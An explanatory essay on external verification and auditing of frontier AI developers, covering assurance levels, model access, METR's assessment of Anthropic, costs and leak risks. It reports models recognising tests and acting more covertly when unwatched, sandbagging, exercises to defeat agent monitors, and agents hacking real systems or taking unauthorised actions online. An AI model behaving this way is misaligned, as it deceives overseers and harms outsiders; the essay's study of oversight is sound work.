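# How deeply to verify AI developers, and at what cost

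## What is external verification of AI developers, and how deep can it go?

External verification of AI developers means checking what AI companies say about their systems, using people or methods that those companies do not control. It mainly concerns frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These companies test their own models before release and publish some of the results, usually in a report called a system card. Outsiders can try the released product but cannot see most of the evidence behind the report. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) wrote that consumers, businesses and governments "simply have to trust" what the companies say about these tests.

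Demand for outside checks rose in 2026 after AI agents under test attacked business and government computer systems, including those of the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to evaluation by independent third parties, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and California enacted a law on standards for "independent verification organizations". Evaluating and auditing are different jobs, and a company that pays for one does not also get the other, though the same article describes evaluators as people who audit AI systems.

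Checks also differ in depth, which is how much access, scope, time and freedom to follow up the verifier has. A tester with a two-week login to a chatbot and an inspector who reads training records and questions staff may both report that they found no problem, but the inspector's report deserves far more weight. This raises three questions. Which problems do deeper checks find that shallow ones would miss? How much do deeper checks cost, how long do they take, and how much confidential information do they expose? And can a company's own board, which already has the right to look inside, replace outside verifiers?

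### Claims, evaluations, verification and audits

A claim here is a statement about a model or a company's conduct that someone could show to be false. Developers make such claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, gives "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" as an example of one that outside reviewers might examine.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. To test the weapon claim, evaluators might ask the model a few hundred questions about laboratory procedure and have specialists grade the answers. The resulting score would not settle the claim, because "cannot" covers every way of asking and the test covers only some. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behaviour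 evaluators find is a lower bound on the harm a system could do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from such results about settings other than the one tested.

A verifier starts with the company's statement and tries to confirm or refute it. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to do this. Verifiers can rerun the company's own weapon tests, ideally on a near-identical model with the original prompts and scoring rules. Reruns often expose mistakes in the original work, or scores that shift with small changes of wording. Verifiers can also review the method, since a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to build a weapon. Or they can check the reasoning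 that leads from the scores to the word "cannot" in the company's statement, looking for gaps such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Each approach can miss problems. Reviewing the method won't reveal that someone ran the test wrongly, and reviewing the reasoning relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they do work.

An audit is wider. As Brundage and colleagues use the term, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor of the weapon claim would want the test scores and would also ask whether the tested model is the one customers use, who decided that the scores were good enough, whether employees have a version without the safeguards, and how easily a thief could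 copy the model. The auditor then reports a conclusion and how confident they are in it.

### The dimensions of depth

A verifier with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and read outputs. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only this level of access in January 2026. Grey-box access adds a partial view of what happens between input and output, such as the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A verifier with white-box access can inspect or alter the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with any input. It can also read the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from a given input.

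Black-box testers can check the weapon claim only up to a point, because if the model refuses every question about weapons, they cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or only refuses to give it. They can find out by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, let evaluators see when an ability appeared. Developers shape models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Training records that show what earned the score therefore give evaluators a better idea of what the model learned to do. Staff can tell an interviewer whether anyone follows the written policy.

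Verification varies in scope as well as access. A check may cover one model or the whole organisation, and it may stop at released products or extend to internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model for its own work, such as writing software, whether or not the model is ever released. Brundage and colleagues argue for covering the whole organisation, because auditors can be right about the part they examined and wrong about the company, which they call an abstraction error. The weapon claim could be true of a public chatbot but false of a customised version sold to one client. It could also become false when somebody relaxes a filter, even if the weights stay the same. It could fail, too, if a user split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts, or if a thief took the weights and ran them without a filter.

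Widening the scope makes the results less precise. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University and a co-author of the auditing paper, told NPR that each step from model to system to groups of interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result. "It's a mess," she said. So evaluators can often answer a narrow question fairly precisely but give only a rough answer to the broad question that the public cares about. For a claim about weapons, the broad question still seems the right one, because the harm would come through whichever version had the weakest protection.

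Evaluators also have little time with a model, rarely more than a few weeks and often only days, whereas aviation certification takes months. Findings can quickly become outdated, because a company can change its product the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. They also want automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

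Whether outsiders learn what a verifier found depends on the verifier's independence and right to publish. Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Most evaluations are done under confidential contracts that the two sides negotiate case by case, and these may give the developer the right to remove material from the evaluator's published report. One partial remedy is to let the evaluator read the full text and say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable, which the nonprofit evaluator METR has done. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked for much more, including full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff.

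### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these dimensions into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level indicates how far a sceptical outsider can rely on an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. For example, an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels differ in duration, access and readiness as follows.

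| Level | Duration | Typical access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus its chain of thought and the option to switch filters off; some internal documents | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs and data; safety documents, decision records and staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
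| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing records; any process, decision or relevant employee | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, signed evidence from chips and short-notice inspections | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities and make a limited attempt to break the safeguards. They can find abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. They take the company's word on nearly everything else, so they would miss an ability that only skilled prompting draws out, or a model the company did not mention. The most they could conclude about the weapon claim is that they found no evidence of reliable help to a novice in three weeks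 of testing. Brundage and colleagues concede that this would not count as an audit under some professions' standards. They include it because it improves on self-assessment, and they count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's evaluations, confirm that the model they tested is the model in use, and compare actual release decisions with the written policy. They also look for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. These checks can expose negligence and cherry-picked results. On the weapon claim, the auditors could report that they had reproduced the company's finding and that the company had followed its own release rule. They still assume that the parts they sampled resemble the rest and that nobody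 is actively deceiving them.

This last assumption is the main difference between the lower and upper levels of the scale. Auditors at the lower levels look for error, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 auditors also look for fraud. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the difficulty of detecting fraud as the "Volkswagen problem" in a conversation for the legal publication Lawfare. The name refers to the carmaker whose diesel cars kept their emissions within the limits only when software detected an official test.

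At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default. Auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and they use compute accounting, the systematic tracking of computing power, to look for large undeclared training runs. They should catch most concealment, but a deception elaborate enough to compromise the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties, could still defeat them.

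AAL-4 auditors assume that a well-funded adversary will take every chance to cheat. Several teams work separately, chips supply signed evidence of their configuration and state, and technicians destructively test sample chips for tampering. Such a regime could reveal even fairly small hidden training runs, though a wholly new method of evasion would remain possible. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

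They propose AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As a rough test, they suggest counting a company as leading if, in the past year, it has produced a system within three months of the best at the time. They don't yet recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for any company. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and they called for research and pilots on both.

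The scale is a useful vocabulary, but there is not yet much reason to treat it as more than that. Brundage and colleagues call the levels "preliminary sketches". They based their lists of what each level would catch on reasoning and on analogies with accounting and arms control, not on counts of problems found. Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have some stake in the demand for them.

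### Who does the checking

The field is small. METR tests how much models can do without human help and reviews developers' own assessments of risk. Apollo Research focuses on deceptive behaviour by models. Transluce, a research nonprofit, develops methods for examining how AI systems behave. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and found faults that developers then fixed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank co-founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its goal is to make outside auditing "effective and universal". He told Kahn that AVERI was not interested in conducting audits itself.

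Company boards and advisory boards also oversee AI developers, but neither is strictly external, since directors are part of the company and the company usually picks its own advisers. Directors can demand documents that no outside evaluator sees and can, in principle, stop a release, while an advisory board can only make recommendations. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give directors the full, unredacted report, so the board would read the results of outside verification but not do the checking itself.

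## What does deeper access reveal?

Black-box tests can more easily prove that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because a thousand harmless answers show only what the model did with a thousand inputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra likewise argued around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs, but not that it has none. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need deeper access. That argument is now harder to dispute, because some newer models can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave better during the test.

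### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests often use staged scenarios, such as a fictional company whose files include an unguarded password, and a capable model may notice that the scenario looks staged. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls this ability evaluation awareness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all reported in system cards that their models speculated in their chain of thought about being in a test.

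Noticing a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. To find out whether this happens, Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI model, during tests for covert actions, which are things a model does and conceals. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

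An ordinary test would therefore have understated o3's rate of covert actions, by almost half in the first comparison. Testers would still have found the behaviour, since a rate of 13% is hard to miss. It would be more worrying if a model reacted more strongly to being tested and misbehaved so rarely during tests that testers saw nothing.

Reading the chain of thought can't rule this out, because a model may register that it is being tested without writing so. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in its Mythos Preview model using probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect whether a network is representing a particular idea, and a tool that turns activations into words. According to Apollo, this analysis found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. With another tool that turns activations into words, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16%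 of the time, although the model never mentioned it. These rates are rough because they depend on the choice of test and on how well the tool reads activations, but they suggest that an evaluator who reads only the chain of thought will miss most of the awareness.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that 20 out of every 100 models have some hazard, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and that the test never raises a false alarm, so all 80 safe models pass. The chance that a model that passes is safe then depends on how many of the 20 hazardous models the test catches.

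| Share of hazards the test catches | Hazardous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a model which passed is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 90 | 11% |
| 90% | 2 | 82 | 2.4% |
| 20% | 16 | 96 | 17% |

If *p* is the chance of a hazard before the test and *d* is the share of hazards the test catches, the chance of a hazard after a pass is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

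If the risk is 20%, passing a test that catches half of hazards lowers it to 11%. If models recognise the test and detection falls to 20%, a pass lowers the risk only to 17%. The testers may not know that detection has fallen, and would then still report 11%. For a pass to lower the risk to 1%, the test would have to catch about 96% of hazards.

Running more tests helps if the tests miss different hazardous models. If two independent tests each catch half of the hazardous models, a model that passes both still has about a 6% chance of being hazardous. But if both tests look staged to the same models, the second adds little.

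False alarms hardly change the risk that remains after a pass, but they make a fail less informative. If the 90% test also wrongly flagged one safe model in ten, the risk after a pass would be 2.7%, while about three in ten models that failed would be safe. White-box tools may well produce false alarms, since a probe for evaluation awareness might also respond to a model merely discussing tests.

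These figures are illustrative. Real evaluators would have to estimate both the initial risk and the detection rate, and black-box testers have no good way to measure how often a model has fooled them.

### What each kind of access adds

Deeper access can raise the detection rate because it gives evaluators evidence beyond the model's behaviour in the test. In the raw chain of thought, evaluators can see when a model writes that it may be in a test, and they get one indication of whether a deception was deliberate or accidental. If they are also allowed to edit the chain of thought, they can run experiments like the one on o3, which show whether awareness of the test changed the model's behaviour.

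Apollo argues that safety training may suppress a tendency to deceive or seek power without removing it. Testing a helpful-only model, or one with weaker safeguards, can reveal such a tendency. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples, can similarly reveal hidden abilities. If a model fails a task but does it well after very little training, it probably had most of the ability already.

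With access to activations, evaluators can compare a model's answers with what the network represents internally. Apollo expects that signs of deception will be harder for training to hide there than in the answers. Evaluators can also steer the model by finding the pattern of activations that corresponds to an idea and suppressing or strengthening it while the model runs. When Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Steering therefore lets evaluators repeat a test on a model that is less likely to treat it as a test.

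Apollo wants developers to offer outside evaluators all of this, plus any other access the developers' own testers use, unless a developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it has a stake in how much access evaluators get. It also advises evaluators to assume that awareness materially affects every black-box result. Experiments on a few models can't establish that, but the advice still seems sound as a precaution because black-box testers can't measure the effect themselves. Much of the evidence comes from developers' own white-box work, which outsiders can't repeat without the access Apollo wants.

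Even with full access to a model, evaluators would need internal documents, data and interviews to determine whether a company's public account matches what its staff believe. METR obtained all three at Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The news blog Bot Mutiny, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), put the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment but had free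 use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

METR's access was broad. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the material it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, computing power used in training, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code written and spending on AI agents. METR also held about fifteen interviews, and two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI R&D spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for it. The interviews left out some especially sensitive topics by prior agreement, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

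METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In that respect it had less than black-box access, though it saw records that outside testers normally don't see. METR was studying the company's rate of progress, so not being able to try the models probably mattered less than it would have in a safety test. But METR could not rerun the benchmarks on those models and had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

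METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Most but not all of the staff on the project reached this view.

The main public evidence is a benchmark index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At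 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration, so the benchmarks alone leave it fairly uncertain whether progress sped up.

The estimate also fell, to 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Access to unreleased models did the most to change how METR could read the trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had already published in its Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer, unreleased models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that three of those models finished training between July and October. Thezvi thinks that someone looking only at public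 models could still have argued for a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. Including the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration the more plausible reading.

METR was less sure about the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

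In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

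METR gave reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. But METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

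The team saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. A team that left after two or three weeks might have published a different conclusion.

### Public and private versions of the August risk report

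METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks from its models. According to Benzinga (2026), the report said that AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic added that it was less confident of this than before. Its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, with models scoring too close to the top for the tests to show further gains.

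Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

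The public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, but its wording was misleading in a way no black-box test could have shown. METR could judge how it misled only because it had the private report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

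The understatement mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Evaluators can find some faults by examining a company's reasoning alone. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the company had relied on a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it poor evidence about the overall risk. But METR also needed the company's private text to show that a public claim understated what the company had written there.

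### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages and could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Thezvi notes that Anthropic also cut the analysis of bottlenecks, which any forecast of further acceleration partly depends on.

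METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It admitted that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it. Much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust that METR weighed ambiguous evidence well, which is harder than trusting it to report a number honestly.

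Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them more fully in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

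The safety argument is reasonable, since a recipe for faster AI research would be useful to any competitor. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and the same cuts also protected its commercial position. An outsider can't tell how much of the material it would have withheld on safety grounds alone. To its credit, the company let METR publish unflattering conclusions, including the criticism of Anthropic's own August report.

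### A shorter investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR had taken a very different approach to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, spending only a few days on site and delegating much of the analysis to AI agents. On 26 August it published its findings on the OpenAI agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, calling the work a "brief independent investigation".

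The question was also narrower. METR was trying to establish what a particular group of agents had done in a past event, and why. At Anthropic, it had to estimate a rate of progress, work out the causes and judge whether the trend would continue. A few days can be enough to examine records of a known event, but would not have been enough for the Anthropic assessment, in which METR kept changing its mind about bottlenecks.

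Delegating analysis to AI agents saves time but adds a source of error. If the agents misread or overlook an important record, their human supervisors may never look at it. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis exactly.

Even so, outsiders could examine the evidence better than they could for the Anthropic assessment. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret the events about as well as she can. METR saw far more during its eleven-week assessment at Anthropic, but readers of that assessment had to rely more on METR's judgement. An evaluator's depth of access is therefore a poor guide to how much the public can check.

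### Is there anything to verify yet?

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to talk of verification in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that AI companies do not yet make structured, standard safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. She also argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but a high score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control.

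On this view, a verifier could confirm everything a company said and still leave the public badly informed. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them. She also wants them to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible.

She gives several reasons for publishing. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, which seldom give enough detail for them to copy the methods. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators. If evaluators published only their verdicts, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and nobody could tell.

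Cotra is right about broad claims such as "the risk is low". There is no agreed test for that statement, so an evaluator who endorsed it would be offering an opinion. But evaluators don't need a mature science of AI risk to check companies' narrower claims, such as that the tested model is the one customers use, or that managers followed their own rule before a release. Anthropic's statement that its research was "not yet" twice as fast was precise enough for METR to compare with the private report and criticise.

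The two activities also need much the same access. METR went to Anthropic to investigate a question, much as Cotra recommends, and found an understated claim along the way. Trying to verify claims can improve them too, because a company that knows someone will check its wording has a reason to make it exact.

Her case for publication is harder to defend. She wants competitors to learn enough from published evidence to copy each other's methods, but McCandlish fears they will copy methods that speed up AI development. The conflict is smaller for evidence about safety practices, such as how a company monitors its agents, because a competitor that copied them would become safer. Evidence about what speeds up development is harder to publish without helping competitors speed up too.

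Anthropic's reasons for secrecy do not address Cotra's worry about judging the evaluators. Letting someone else read the unredacted work could address it without full publication. Thezvi suggests that the US Congress demand METR's full report from Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary. A second team of evaluators could also read all 100 pages and say whether it would have reached the same conclusions.

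## What does verification cost, and when is a deeper check worth it?

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, which is very little by the standards of the AI industry. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Even if everyone on the project had earned that much, wages would have come to only about $270,000. But a deep check also requires computing, the developer's staff time and the time of experts who are in short supply, and it risks leaking secrets.

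### Pay, computing and materials

Narrower checks can be deep and still cost little in wages. METR's *Updates* describes two 2026 exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did it at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. At METR's top salary, three weeks of one person's work costs about $29,000.

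Wages for a single project leave out managers, offices and the years of research behind the tests. METR's budget gives a better idea of the full cost. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work, on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring, could use about $5 million in 2026. This was a fundraising appeal, so the figures are what METR hoped to spend.

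Computing costs are harder to see because AI companies cover many of them. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", the units of text by which companies meter use of their models. Starting in March 2026, an attacker stole about $600,000 worth of METR's free credits over three weeks, more than twice the wage bill estimated above for the Anthropic project. METR (2026) says it was slow to notice partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens. An evaluator that paid the normal price for computing might well spend more on it than on staff.

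Testing also costs more as models improve, because testers need longer and harder tasks, which use more computing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some security benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test in which models exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company told him that its model could instead look for new flaws on the open internet, which would be cheaper for the tester but would shift the risk to whoever runs the vulnerable software.

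### Who has money for evaluation

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026), and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Comparing these figures probably exaggerates the growth in METR's funding, because donors may pay commitments over several years. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors. That is more than METR's total contributions for the year, so some of the money must have counted towards other years.

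Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about thirty in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. LMArena, which ranks models using feedback from the public, raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion. LMArena (2026) said its paid evaluation service had reached annualised revenue of more than $30 million within four months of launch.

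These companies mostly measure how useful models are. A law firm will pay to learn which model drafts the best contracts, and a developer will pay to learn why customers prefer a competitor's model. Neither has as much reason to pay for evidence that a model might escape human control, since most of the benefit would go to other people. So the commercial boom is weak evidence that safety verification will grow at the same pace, although safety verifiers could use some of the same staff and tools.

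The direct cost of verification is tiny for the largest developers. The leading companies have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, according to CNBC. All of METR's new commitments come to 0.7% of $10 billion. An Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), from the research group MINT. If such an audit cost $5 million, the same as a year of one of METR's lines of work, it would cost a company just over the threshold 1% of its revenue. That would be noticeable but hardly ruinous, and the share would shrink as revenue grew. The same bill could be prohibitive for a small developer, which is a good reason for a revenue threshold.

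The cost of the developer's own staff time is harder to estimate. Besides the interviews and redactions, METR's assessment required two Anthropic specialists to gather data. If each spent half their time on it over the eleven weeks, they contributed eleven person-weeks, compared with about twenty-seven for METR's team. Their wages matter less than the work they would otherwise have done, which was probably similar research for Anthropic. Taking people off other work delays new models only if that work was the bottleneck.

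### Leaks

When a developer shares secrets with an evaluator, they can be stolen from one more place. METR sorts the material it holds into four categories by sensitivity. The least sensitive is published material, followed by unpublished results and access keys for public models. The third category covers private models, hidden chains of thought and models without their usual safeguards. The fourth covers a company's most closely held information, such as how it designs and trains its models and when it plans to release them. Deeper checks require more material from the last two categories.

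Attackers targeted METR twice in the first half of 2026. The March theft began on a personal cloud server where a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents. AI had written much of the server's software, and a fault in that software silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked one of the agents for its access key, and the agent gave it. METR thinks the attacker had been searching newly registered websites for this kind of mistake.

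METR might have caught the theft earlier if it had been paying for the tokens, since a large bill would have attracted attention. It also had no way at the time to set a spending limit on keys like this one, and its staff were used to seeing odd errors from models under test.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick staff into giving up their logins. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly let people query one of its databases through a public website. A bug let outsiders reach unpublished results, and METR had also accidentally put some private-model data in that database.

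METR took the service down during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found it and told METR, which paid a reward. The hackers had probed the service in passing, but METR saw no sign that they found the bug or obtained any private data.

METR took security fairly seriously before these incidents. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most secret information restricted to small groups of staff. An outside auditor had also reviewed the design of METR's controls (METR, *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*, 2025), but the review covered only one evaluation platform as it stood on 1 August 2025, not a researcher's personal server. The internal barriers probably helped in March, when the stolen key gave access only to public models. They worked less well in May,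 when private data turned up in the wrong database.

Since then METR has separated its public websites from its internal systems, added alerts for unusual spending and hired a security lead. In September it advertised for someone to run a dedicated security team (*Chief Information Security Officer*). This is a heavy burden for an organisation with fewer than fifty staff, and most of it would remain even if METR did fewer assessments. That favours a few large evaluators over many small ones, even though having more evaluators would give the public more independent opinions.

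To compare the risk of leaks with the other costs, suppose that a secret is worth $1 billion to its owner and that sharing it with an evaluator adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak. The expected loss is $1 million, nearly four times the wages for the Anthropic project. The value and the probability are both invented, and METR's record of two near misses and no known loss of a developer's secrets is too short to provide better estimates. The calculation counts only the added risk because thousands of the developer's own employees may already be able to leak something. To keep that added risk down, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

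Testing can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. The models were running without cyber safeguards, as evaluators often need them to. In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of these models internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. METR said in August that a first scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Evaluators who get models without safeguards need much better containment than those who test the public version.

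### Too few people, and too little time

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funds. METR had about 35 employees then. But its *Progress Report* (2026) for donors, which covers March to June, says that strong interest from candidates had helped METR hire excellent researchers. The two accounts are compatible if METR filled many posts and still wanted more people than it could find. METR also had reason to emphasise its successes to donors.

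In November, METR's website listed 25 technical staff. If they did nothing else and any of them could stand in for any other, they could carry out nearly fifty assessments a year of the size of the Anthropic one. METR's true capacity is far smaller, because its staff have different skills and also develop new tests, investigate incidents and review companies' risk reports. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

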